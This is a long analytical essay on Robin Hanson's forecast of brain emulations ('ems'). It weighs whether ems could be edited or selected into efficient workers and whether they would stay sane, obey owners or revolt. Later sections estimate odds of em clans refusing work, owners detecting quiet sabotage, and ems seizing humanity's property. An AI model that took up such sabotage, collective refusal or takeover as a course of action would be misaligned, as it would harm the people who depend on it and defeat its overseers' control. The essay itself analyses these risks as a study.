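In a 2016 comment on an Econlib post by Caplan, Mark Bahner took this as a reason to expect ems only as a scientific curiosity. He saw no sense in building a computer with human prejudice, greed and laziness. Hanson had told him that an em without those traits wouldn't be an em, and Bahner replied that in that case ems were a bad deal. He expected computers to drive cars and robots to build houses, rather than ems with a gift for either.

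The last step of the objection doesn't follow from its premises. Employers have always hired whole people and gotten a lot of useful work from them. At most, the premises show that an em would work much as a person does, which is a problem only if something else works better or costs less.

Hanson accepts most of the premises and welcomes the result. He told Horgan that ems would inherit their desires, including ones that no longer serve any purpose, from evolution's "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for a program too tangled to follow. His forecasts depend on this, because he predicts the friendships, careers and cities of ems from evidence about human ones. That evidence would be of little use if employers could make ems unlike humans.

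Other readers think employers would do that. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), imagines them adjusting ems until little about the ems is human except the outline. Caplan also expects most ems to have "little human personality", though he puts more weight on picking docile people to copy than on editing the copies.

### Why Hanson thinks brains are tangled

Programmers call a system modular if they can change one part without having to change the others. In an integrated system, changing one part affects many others. Hanson argues in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that brains are better integrated than software but less modular, and attributes the difference to a shortage of space.

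A programmer who needs a new function can write it separately and keep its links to the rest of the program few and simple. Memory is plentiful, so it hardly matters if the new code repeats existing code. Evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so a new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or more efficient use of existing tissue. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy (a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest), so over millions of years, Hanson thinks, evolution found general-purpose parts and used each of them for many things, which makes them hard to remove.

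Hanson adds in *A Tangled Task Future* that the most tangled parts of the brain are two large networks, one for attention, working memory and decisions, and the other for mind-wandering, self-reflection and retrieving long-term memories. On this account, deleting daydreaming could damage a lawyer's memory of her cases, because both depend on the same network. Hanson compares human minds to legacy systems, old programs that their owners adapt instead of replacing because so much else depends on them.

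This account is compatible with his reply to Jones, despite an apparent conflict. There he stressed how neatly evolution divides bodies into organs and cells into compartments, but that claim concerns a different level of organization. A brain could have well-defined neurons while its habits and skills were hopelessly mixed together, just as a tangled program can run on a processor with clean circuits. In that case, an engineer could copy the mind but not edit it.

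Another of Hanson's claims is harder to reconcile with the objection. He says that brains withstand local damage much better than software does, perhaps because they have more redundancy. An employer might therefore expect to remove small pieces of a brain without doing much harm. But redundancy also protects the distractions. A grudge that many regions help to maintain, for example, would survive the loss of any one of them.

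He has suggested testing the theory on programs written by other programs. If the theory is right, these should be even more modular than human code, less well organised and harder to keep in use. One reader replied that programmers do throw such code away and regenerate it whenever its specification changes. But they may do so only because regenerating it takes little effort. The test would also provide only indirect evidence about brains.

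### Old code that nobody can edit

In June 2016 Hanson argued on a mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought ems could keep their important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked him to imagine having dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs, but only as object code (the machine instructions a computer runs), without the readable source code the programmers wrote. It would be very hard to work out a clean, generic financial program from these, and Hanson thinks it would be hard to work out a generic mind from scanned brains for the same reason.

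Smigrodzki replied that brains are a different kind of software:

- Ems are minor variations on one design, whereas old programs use a bewildering variety of languages and structures.
- Whole scientific disciplines describe the brain, and by the time anyone can make ems they will know far more.
- Brains organise themselves from a small number of principles, and most of their detail comes from experience.
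- A few hundred electrodes and some software can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord, so the brain must have parts that engineers can separate.

Hanson answered that plenty of software also learns from data, and that decades-old statistical programs would be just as hard to untangle. He said that one success with electrodes proves little, and that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, whether they depend on only a few principles, or whether all their parts use the same "language".

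Smigrodzki is right about the amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 0.75 gigabytes, while the storage estimate for one em was 3.5 million gigabytes, nearly five million times as much. Nearly all the detail must therefore come from growth and experience. But this helps somebody build a new mind, not edit an old one. The lawyer learned both her skills and her grudges, and her brain stored both by changing synapses. Knowing the rules by which synapses change doesn't reveal which ones hold a grudge. An engineer who used those rules to grow a new mind without grudges would also have to teach it law.

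The electrodes show that movement commands can leave the brain through a fairly simple interface, much as cochlear implants show that sound can enter through one. The decision to move still comes from the user's own cortex.

Hanson's comparison doesn't rule out all editing, though, because programmers sometimes change programs without the source code. In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a security hole in Office's old Equation Editor, and outside researchers who examined the fix concluded that someone had altered the compiled program directly. People soon found more holes, and two months later Microsoft removed the editor. An em's owner could similarly make a small patch at a known spot but not reorganise the whole. She would also have some advantages, since she could pause the em, record any neuron, and undo a change that went wrong.

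### Alexander's stripped-down workers

Hanson's book allows for such patches. He predicts that ems may suppress their own sexuality, perhaps with a switch, because sex takes time and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander remarks that he can already do this to people with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects other psychiatric drugs to allow similar changes. An em has no body to suffer side effects, an editor could apply the simulated drug to one small region of the brain, and a saved copy could replace any em that went wrong. Researchers could also run randomised trials on thousands of identical copies.

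Alexander worries most about two changes. One is a permanent dose of something like Adderall, a stimulant that helps people concentrate, in only the brain regions where it is useful. The other is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. He argues that if bosses controlled their workers' reward centres, they could have workers who think only about the task and never want to think about anything else.

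Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates what human habits do. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, and love and sex help people form and maintain relationships. Hanson points to Alexander himself, who holds a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, and doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreams would make him much more productive. He grants that the most competitive minds won't be exactly like today's, but expects their makers to repair and reuse what today's minds already contain.

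These examples show that distractions can be useful, but not that people have the right amount of them for office work. Human minds evolved for foraging in small groups, and it is very unlikely that the same amount of distraction is also best for drafting contracts.

A reader of the reply pointed out that a small improvement could make a lot of money. Suppose researchers find a change that lets an em do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, and license it for 5 per cent of her wages. An em who works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour earns $40,000 and pays $2,000. A million copies would bring in $2 billion a year, so somebody will try almost any edit that looks promising.

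### How much distraction to remove

The formula for errors in the crab circuit suggests why a small edit might pay when a large one doesn't. Let c be the share of some distraction that an editor removes, from 0 to 1. The time saved is roughly proportional to c. If the brain was working fairly well to begin with, the damage to skills is tiny for small changes and grows with the square of c. The net change in output is then

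gain = gc − ½λc²

where g is what the employer would gain by removing the whole distraction if it were unconnected to anything else, and λ measures how tangled it is with useful abilities. Suppose that g is 10 per cent and λ is 40 per cent. These figures are invented.

| Share removed (c) | Time saved | Damage to skills | Net change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | +0.8 per cent |
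| 25 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 1.25 per cent | +1.25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | −10 per cent |

The best edit removes g/λ of the distraction, here a quarter, and removing more than half does more harm than good. If λ were only 5 per cent, removing all of it would be worthwhile, as Alexander expects. Much of his disagreement with Hanson is about the size of λ, which probably varies between distractions. A real brain could also have thresholds that a smooth curve leaves out, so that a change does nothing until it suddenly causes a seizure.

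### Patients who lost their judgement

EVR is the best-known modern patient whose brain lost some of its emotional machinery. He was a successful accountant before he suffered damage to the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that his intellect and memory stayed above average and that he did well on many neuropsychological tests. Yet he could take two hours to choose a restaurant, drifted from job to job, divorced twice in two years, and went bankrupt after joining a venture with a man of doubtful reputation.

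*Economic and social values in the brain* compares him with Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848. Gage's memory seemed perfect, but he had lost his sense of what things were worth and would not have sold a few river pebbles for $1,000. According to *Emotion-based learning*, such patients often have normal intelligence but fail to learn from their mistakes, and many lose their careers and money.

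The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that these patients lack a kind of learned hunch. When a healthy person reconsiders an option that has turned out badly before, her body reacts, perhaps with a quicker pulse or sweatier palms, and the reaction steers her away. Damasio called these reactions somatic markers.

With Antoine Bechara and others, he devised the Iowa Gambling Task to measure the problem. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* explains, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but the $100 decks also carry heavier fines. Ten cards from a $100 deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, for a net loss of $250, while ten from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250, for a net gain of $250.

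Healthy players usually drift towards the modest decks, while the patients kept choosing the generous ones. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients' skin reacted when they won or lost, but that they developed no warning reaction before a draw to distinguish good decks from bad. In another version, the punishment came at once and the reward later, and the patients still chose badly. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, this suggested that they were insensitive to future consequences in general, not just greedy for rewards.

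If Damasio is right, an editor who deletes a lawyer's anxiety may also delete the unease that makes her reread a suspicious clause. But the evidence for his theory has drawn heavy criticism:

- Maia and McClelland argued that players don't need hunches because they consciously work out the good decks early on. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes how they replaced Bechara's open-ended questions with more precise ones to find out what players knew.
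- In the original task, one bad deck looks good at first because its large losses come late. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* explains that players have to reverse an early impression, which these patients find hard anyway.
- *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that decisions depend on feedback from the body, and calls the theory a weakened version of one from the nineteenth century.

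Defenders reply that none of this is fatal and that other kinds of evidence support the theory, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* compared 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the middle frontal lobe and one, MJ, who had it on both. In a betting game, irrelevant features of earlier choices influenced the patients less than the healthy players. MJ had held a fairly demanding job before his injury and came to the clinic with a disturbed personality, so an employer who looked only at his bets would have mistaken the injury for an improvement.

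The somatic marker theory may well be wrong, but EVR's ruined career is still good evidence that a person can lose the judgement a job requires while keeping the intelligence that tests measure. It is weaker evidence that losing emotion was the cause, because an injury destroys everything the tissue did. Somebody editing an em could make a much smaller change, such as reducing anxiety by a tenth while leaving every neuron in place.

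### Regions with many jobs

Brain scans of healthy people support Hanson's view that evolution reused the same parts. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed more than 1,400 functional MRI experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. But each region contained many millions of neurons, so neighbouring groups of cells could have had separate functions that the scans couldn't distinguish.

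Recordings from individual neurons are more precise. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled the work of 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory. The researchers trained 139 mice to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen by turning a small wheel. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. During the task, 699 probes across 279 brain areas recorded signals from more than 620,000 neurons or small clusters of neurons. The team could cleanly isolate about 75,700 of these.

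Signals about the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain, while signals about the visual pattern were confined to fewer areas. An engineer would therefore not find a decision module with a clear boundary, though vision might be easier to separate.

But a recording shows only where a signal is present, not where the animal needs it. Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which silencing regions that seemed to be involved in a decision changed the animals' behavior little. Much of the activity the probes picked up could therefore be unnecessary for the task. To find out which parts are unnecessary, researchers would have to silence them one at a time, which is slow in mice but would be easy in an em.

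### Losses that leave the rest intact

The classic evidence that parts of a mind can be separated comes from Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after brain surgery. His IQ was 104 before the surgery and 112 after it. He could also learn physical skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. Learning facts and learning skills must therefore depend on partly separate machinery.

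The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories, belongs to the network Hanson links with mind-wandering. In 2018 Cornelia McCormick and colleagues at University College London followed six patients with hippocampal damage through their days and asked at intervals what they were thinking about. The patients' minds wandered as often as other people's, but their thoughts stayed in the present and consisted mostly of words and facts. Healthy people pictured scenes from the past and future, which is what makes daydreams useful, so the damage had removed the benefit of mind-wandering without reducing the interruptions.

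People who are born unable to feel pain usually have normal intelligence. Many of them lack a working version of one sodium channel, which nerves need to send pain signals. They typically can't smell either, because the nose uses the same channel. Some die young because nothing warns them of injury. One boy in Pakistan, who performed in the street by walking on hot coals, died after jumping off a roof. Ems have no bodies to injure, so painlessness would be much less dangerous for them. But this channel works mainly in nerves outside the brain, so disabling it mainly removes an input to the mind rather than changing the mind itself.

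Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, comes closer to what an employer would want. A rare mutation raises her level of a natural chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis, and she feels little pain and hardly any anxiety or fear. She held a responsible job for years without knowing that she was unusual. She is also forgetful and often loses a word mid-sentence. Hers is only one case, but it shows that a person can feel much less distress than most people and still do ordinary work, though with a somewhat worse memory.

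Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of the brain in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to talk, walk and attend ordinary schools, though they usually have a weak hand and can't see half of their visual field. Doing the same to an em might reduce the memory it needs by almost half, which would tempt its owner. But the operation works best in young children, whose remaining hemisphere can take over the functions of the other. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most of her speech. The operation also doesn't remove distractions. Patients keep their whole personalities, which is good evidence that the brain has redundancy but little evidence that anyone could remove a particular distraction, such as a grudge.

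Drugs are the closest thing to the edits Alexander describes. Antidepressants like Paxil reduce sexual desire in a large share of the people who take them, and most of those people carry on working. Many also say their feelings in general have become duller, so even this edit affects more than sexual desire.

Stimulants help many people with attention disorders, but they help healthy people less. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues in Australia gave 40 healthy volunteers three stimulants or a placebo, then asked them to solve puzzles that involved packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers spent longer on the puzzles and tried more moves, but their moves were worse. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The volunteers took single doses that reached the whole brain, and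 an em's editor could be much more selective. Still, Alexander's prediction depends on extra concentration producing better work, which did not happen in this study.

### Editing by trial and selection

An editor doesn't have to understand a mind to improve it. She could make a thousand copies of an em, change each in a different way, give them all a day's work and keep the best. Breeders improved crops and livestock like this for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

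A thousand eight-hour trials would take 8,000 hours of em time. They would cost $320 million at $40,000 an hour, the estimate for today's hardware, but only $160,000 at $20 an hour, which is less than many companies spend on testing a website.

The number of tests a thorough search needs depends on how the edits combine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an editor can turn each of 100 types of receptor or channel up or down in each of 200 brain regions. That makes 40,000 single edits and about 800 million pairs. If the brain is modular, she could test the single edits and add up the good ones. But in an integrated brain, two edits that help on their own may be harmful together, so she would have to test combinations.

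| Search | Em hours | Cost at $40,000 an hour | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 edits, eight hours each | 8,000 | $320 million | $160,000 |
| All 40,000 single edits, eight hours each | 320,000 | $12.8 billion | $6.4 million |
| All 800 million pairs, eight hours each | 6.4 billion | $256 trillion | $128 billion |
| 1,000 edits, one working year each | 2 million | $80 billion | $40 million |

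She wouldn't need to test every pair. She could keep the best edit, try the next round of changes on that copy, and repeat. Evolution also improves designs whose parts depend on each other this way, though the process can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the design worse.

Luck is another problem. Suppose that an em's output varies from day to day by about 20 per cent, and that none of the thousand edits has any effect. The best copy will still look about 65 per cent more productive than average, because it had the luckiest day out of a thousand. The editor would have to test the leaders again. If she gave each of the top ten 100 more trials, chance would shift each copy's average output by only about 2 per cent either way. This would double the bill, but at $20 an hour the extra cost is trivial.

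### What an eight-hour trial would miss

EVR would probably have passed an eight-hour trial. He could reason, remember and do an accountant's calculations, but over months he trusted the wrong people and took bad risks. Many of the qualities that make a lawyer valuable also take a long time to notice. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute three years later. A lawyer who feels no resentment might be pleasant to work with for a week, but over a longer period she might let the same opponent cheat her repeatedly.

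An edit can also disturb the processes that let an em learn and stay stable. A faulty learning rule would make synapse strengths drift, but too slowly to notice after one day.

Caplan expects employers to have excellent information about ems, because they can run a few dozen copies under powerful incentives and see what each achieves. Peter McCluskey objected in the comments that this works only if the tasks change little over long stretches of em time. He estimated that an owner who checked on very fast ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their lives. An editor faces a similar difficulty, because the work she tests a copy on may not resemble the work it eventually does.

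Selecting hard for whatever is easy to measure can damage other traits. American dairy farmers have more than quadrupled the milk that each cow gives since the 1940s, partly through breeding. For decades the cows' fertility fell because nobody was selecting for it. It stopped falling after breeders began to measure it and select for it. Someone editing an em could similarly track its honesty, moods and friendships as well as its output, but would have to think to measure them and run the trials for long enough.

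At $20 an hour, longer trials are affordable, since a thousand copies could each work for a year for a total of $40 million. Time is the harder limit. A year of experience takes about ten weeks at five times human speed, the fastest the machine in the earlier estimate could run, so ten rounds of selection would take about two years. At Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, each round would take about nine hours.

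### Small adjustments and large removals

Bahner's objection that the choice is between a whole person and nothing useful fails for small adjustments. Drugs already change people's desire, mood and concentration without making them unemployable. An editor of ems would have finer control than any doctor, and could compare identical copies and undo mistakes. Each gain might be only a few per cent, but a million copies would share it. Employers would probably get a slightly adjusted person.

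Large removals seem riskier. Nobody has found a separate part of the brain that causes distraction and that surgeons could cut out, and the injuries that come closest to removing whole emotional systems have often destroyed the judgement that employers pay for. This evidence is crude, since brain damage is a poor guide to the effects of careful edits. Cameron's case also suggests that some feelings matter less for work than others. But until somebody can tell which neurons hold a skill and which hold a grudge, deleting everything except an em's legal knowledge would most likely impair its judgement, as happened to EVR.

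Hanson's position fits this evidence better than Alexander's, at least for the first ems. Over time, though, small edits could add up to a large change. Fifty improvements of 1 per cent each would raise output by 64 per cent (1.01⁵⁰), and if each round starts from the previous round's best version, the rest of the mind can adapt along the way. A long enough series might produce something like Alexander's single-minded worker, though at some point it would stop being a copy of any particular person. If each round needs a year-long trial on slow hardware, this would take decades. Until then, employers who want ems that seldom daydream would do better to scan people who seldom daydream.

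## Would an unedited human mind make a good worker as software?

An employer using an unedited copy of a suitable person needs it to stay sane and follow instructions. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Eli Dourado doubts that it would stay sane. He argues that human minds evolved for Stone Age foraging and already cope badly with desks and sugar, and says that 15 per cent of people in developed countries are severely depressed. He thinks losing the body would be a far bigger change than moving from the savannah to an office. The makers might simulate a Stone Age diet, sunlight and exercise, but for every factor they controlled there could be thousands they had never considered. He therefore expects ems to go mad quickly, whatever anyone does to help them.

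The depression figure overstates how many people are ill at any one time. Surveys in rich countries find that about 15 per cent of people have major depression at some point in their lives, but only 5 or 6 per cent have it in a given year. An em could also be useless without being insane. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson points out that people on recreational drugs are very good emulations of their sober selves, yet are worth much less at most jobs. Mild but permanent confusion in ems would be enough to defeat the economic argument.

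### What a body supplies

Hanson gives his ems virtual bodies, comfortable virtual homes and offices plain enough not to distract them. This answers part of the objection, because Dourado's thousands of unknown factors affect a brain almost entirely through its nerves and blood. If engineers reproduce the usual signals on those routes, they don't need to know everything in the outside world that once produced them. But they need to know what the usual signals are, and sights and sounds are only the easiest to supply.

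| Signal | What happens when people lack it | What an em would need |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid hormone | Slow thinking, depression, occasionally psychosis | A steady concentration |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone | Exhaustion and low mood | A daily rhythm, with bursts under stress |
| Gut signals | Few obvious mental effects after surgeons cut the main nerve to the stomach | Probably a rough version of hunger and fullness |
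| Touch and body position | Great difficulty moving, but little effect on thinking | A virtual body that moves as the em intends |
| Sleep | Poor attention, then confusion | Time to sleep, or a restart from a rested state |

A simple model of a hormone's concentration H in the blood is

dH/dt = s(t) − H/τ

where s is the rate at which a gland releases the hormone and τ is how long the hormone typically lasts. The harder part is s, because the brain controls the glands and then responds to what they release. An em would need the whole loop to respond normally to stress. But people without a working thyroid take one pill a day, and most of them live and work normally, so a rough imitation may be good enough for some hormones.

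The brain produces the need for sleep, so an accurate em would get tired, and its work would suffer if its owner kept it awake. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported that people who spent six hours a night in bed for two weeks had attention about as poor as after a night without sleep. They were largely unaware of how much worse they had become.

### People cut off from the world

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs, hearing little but a steady hum. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many hallucinated. An em without a virtual body would be worse off, since the students could still eat and feel the bed. But the students' expectations may have caused some of their symptoms. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe showed volunteers a "panic button", had them sign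 a release form, and left them in an ordinary lit room for four hours. The volunteers reported some of the same effects. We can learn little from either experiment about an em with working senses.

Isolation from other people is a closer comparison, because a fast em can't hold a normal conversation with a human. At 1,000 times human speed, it would wait nearly three hours for a ten-second reply. It would need other ems for company, and the first em would have only its own copies. Michel Siffre, a French geologist who spent six months alone in a Texas cave in 1972, became depressed and thought about suicide. The six men who lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, until November 2011, did better. All of them finished, though one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. They had passed a strict selection process, and they had colleagues, tasks and a known end date. Hanson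 expects employers to copy whole teams that work and socialise together, so his ems would be more like the Moscow crew than like Siffre.

People with locked-in syndrome are awake but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only with their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues reported that 47 of 65 such patients described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Nearly half of the patients they had contacted did not reply, and the unhappiest may have been among them. The survey shows that many people can adapt to losing nearly all movement, but their bodies were still supplying hormones and most sensations. An em could move freely, but its hormones and sensations would all be simulated.

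None of these people received subtly wrong signals for years, which is the risk that best fits Dourado's argument. Even so, their cases make his near-certainty look unjustified for an em with a good virtual body and companionship. Researchers could also look for missing signals in emulated animals before emulating humans.

### Starting every day from the same morning

Hanson's ems avoid much of this strain by not lasting long. An em wakes up rested, its owner copies it, and each copy, which Hanson calls a spur, works on a single task for a few hours and then ends or retires. Hanson says that spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three, and simple arithmetic gives the same range. A long-lived em needs hardware even while it sleeps and relaxes. If hardware costs $20 an hour, an hour of work costs $40 from an em that works 12 hours a day, $60 from one that works eight, and $20 from a spur.

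Restarting an em from a saved copy answers Dourado better than giving it a virtual body does. If an em stays sane for one day, its owner can run that day a million times with different work, without ever learning whether it would have stayed sane for a month. But the scan comes from a dead brain, so the em has to wake up, learn to use its virtual body and recover from the shock before anyone can save a rested copy. That could take weeks, and the em would have to stay sane throughout.

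Spurs also lose whatever they learn. When a reader of Caplan's first post on the book asked why anyone would keep an em chef running once it had produced a recipe, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer could keep one long-lived copy who knows the client and use a hundred spurs to check documents and leave notes for that copy.

### Growing old without a body

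Hanson expects long-lived ems to wear out even if they stay healthy. He argues that minds, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become harder to change the more they have adapted. He gave Klein a limit of about a century of experience, but on his book's website he allows "a subjective few centuries".

Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and old people's brains also suffer from lost tissue and damaged blood vessels, which an em need not copy. Experience alone may make a system rigid, as seems to happen in artificial neural networks. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 image-sorting tasks, one after another, and accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline. But brains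 have their own ways of staying adaptable, so the comparison is loose.

Mental ageing would do little to stop ems from taking over most work, because employers already manage with human careers that last only about 40 years. An em's owner could also go back to a younger saved copy and retrain it.

Retirement might be less comfortable than Hanson suggests. He calls it very cheap because retired ems can run slowly, but on current chips a slow em would cost as much as a fast one. To keep costs down, retirees would have to take turns on the same machine and spend most of their time in storage.

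### Choosing whom to copy

Hanson also relies on selection. He expects the most successful ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to rise early. Even if only one person in 10,000 could tolerate an em's life, the world would have 800,000 candidates.

But the first employers could not find them by trial and error. The scan is fatal, and if later scans cost tens of billions of dollars each, as Schons guesses, a thousand would cost tens of trillions. Employers would have to test living volunteers, perhaps with months of isolation or virtual reality, and hope that the results also held for their emulations.

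Caplan expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He argues that this selection undermines Hanson's forecasts, which rely on evidence about ordinary people, and would make most of the detail in *The Age of Em* wrong. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them.

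Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have already varied a great deal in these respects. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. Hanson's ems might work 12 hours a day, which is 72 hours in a six-day week. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He also looked for evidence that slave buyers valued docility and found none, but he did find that they paid more for slaves sold with a guarantee against running away, which is close to what Caplan has in mind.

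The two also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages for Econlib and called the book 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable claims, or 63 per cent, and attributed half of the disagreements to Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like.

Caplan is probably right about jobs such as checking invoices, and Hanson about jobs such as negotiating a merger. But their dispute is about what em society would be like. Even if employers fill the world with docile workaholics, ems will earn most of the income from mental work, either for themselves or for their owners.

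### Would threats work?

Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't motivate ems with threats of pain, hunger or death. Hanson answers that threats seem useful only for the most routine physical work. Employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative use other incentives, and he doubts that torture would make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive.

In his rejoinder, Caplan objects that this research covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly. He thinks slave owners offered rewards as well as punishments because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, would kill nine slaves in ten. He thinks an em's owner would know how much each em could do, and could punish only those who fell short of that.

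The Soviet bomb is a poor example of what coercion can achieve, because the scientists had details of the American design from spies and received generous rewards. The Americans had also built theirs in about three years without such threats. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev is a better example, because he led the design of a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while he was a prisoner. His case shows that coerced experts can do complex work, but not that they do it better than free ones.

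In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguishes several arrangements that people call slavery. Under full control, the owner dictates each action and uses pain freely, as in a galley or a mine. Under mixed control, which was more common for skilled or domestic slaves, the slave decides many details and keeps some of the earnings. Under a debt arrangement, the worker chooses a job and pays the owner. He thinks full control would be inefficient for most em jobs, and that slavery would add little to the other arrangements because it harms motivation.

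The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that Hanson's review gets some of the history wrong. For instance, the review gives the enslaved share of the population in the American South as about 10 per cent, but the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states. Slavery can therefore be much more widespread than Hanson suggests, at least where the work is simple.

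His point about profit doesn't depend on the history. In the wage example at the start of the report, an em with a thousand copies earns $12,000 a year, of which $11,000 pays for hardware and training. An owner who enslaved her would still pay for both and save only the remaining $1,000. If resentment reduced her output by more than about 8 per cent, slavery would lose money even before the cost of guarding her.

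Longer hours might gain the owner little. The economist John Pencavel studied British munitions workers from the First World War and found that they produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. Spurs would avoid that limit without threats, because each one starts rested.

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how ems would become slaves. Caplan expects that most people, and therefore the law, would not regard ems as human. Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans destroy the brain, the people scanned must either expect good treatment or die against their will. This is a good reason to think that the first ems would be volunteers. But a promise of good treatment made before the scan would protect the em only if courts enforced it.

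### When every copy has the same reasons

Copies of one person share her memories, values and grievances, so if one copy refuses a demand, nearly all the others probably will too. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan and expects each clan to negotiate pay as a unit. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a short story in the form of a legal document, every running copy of one man adopts a common commitment to reduce his risk of permanent deletion.

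A clan's bargaining power depends on its competitors. If a lawyer is 5 per cent more productive than the next-best clan, she can hold out for about 5 per cent more. But two productive ems competing for a job are enough to hold its pay down, as Hanson's wage formula assumes. Whether there are two depends on how many people somebody has scanned. Suppose that only one person in a hundred would accept the terms on offer, and that employers can't tell in advance who:

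| People scanned | Chance that at least two accept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 per cent |
| 100 | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 per cent |

The first few ems could therefore delay their employers by refusing to work, though employers could improve their odds by choosing willing volunteers to scan. Once a thousand people had been scanned, refusing would achieve almost nothing.

The similarity of copies also makes them predictable. If 3,000 spurs copied from the same saved state have done a type of task and none has refused, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 will refuse similar tasks (the upper bound is roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure). Quiet sabotage is harder to rule out because the owner may not notice it.

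A spur that ends tonight has little to gain from working hard. But she may reason that if she slacks off, the other spurs will too, and clients will then stop hiring the whole clan. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should treat her own choice as settling what the others do, and this reasoning gives her a motive only if she cares about the copies who carry on. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember something, rather than as death. He adds that ems in unusual situations will suspect they are being tested, which should keep them loyal.

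The extreme form of refusal is revolt. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, though he expects docile ems never to rebel. If about a hundred generations pass in one calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. That figure depends heavily on em speed. At five times human speed, only a fifth of a 25-year generation passes in a calendar year, and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

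McCluskey doubts that human owners could keep very fast ems under control. The owners would need em managers, who would probably sympathise with em workers for the same reasons that human managers sympathise with human workers. That sympathy might protect ems from cruelty, but it would also make a joint refusal easier to organise.

### Bad lives and bad work

An em could still draft sound contracts if it earned bare subsistence, owned nothing and faced deletion that evening. Poverty, slavery and short lives are reasons to object to Hanson's world, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from working. Ems would fail as workers if missing bodily signals left them confused, if they stopped caring about the results, or if they collectively refused to work before employers had anyone else to copy.

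Misery belongs partly in both groups. Depressed people concentrate badly, so the owner of a long-lived em has a financial reason to keep it reasonably content. The owner of a spur has much less reason, because any misery that builds up during the afternoon ends when the spur is deleted, and the next spur starts in the same cheerful state as the last.

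## Is it better to copy the brain or to engineer intelligence directly?

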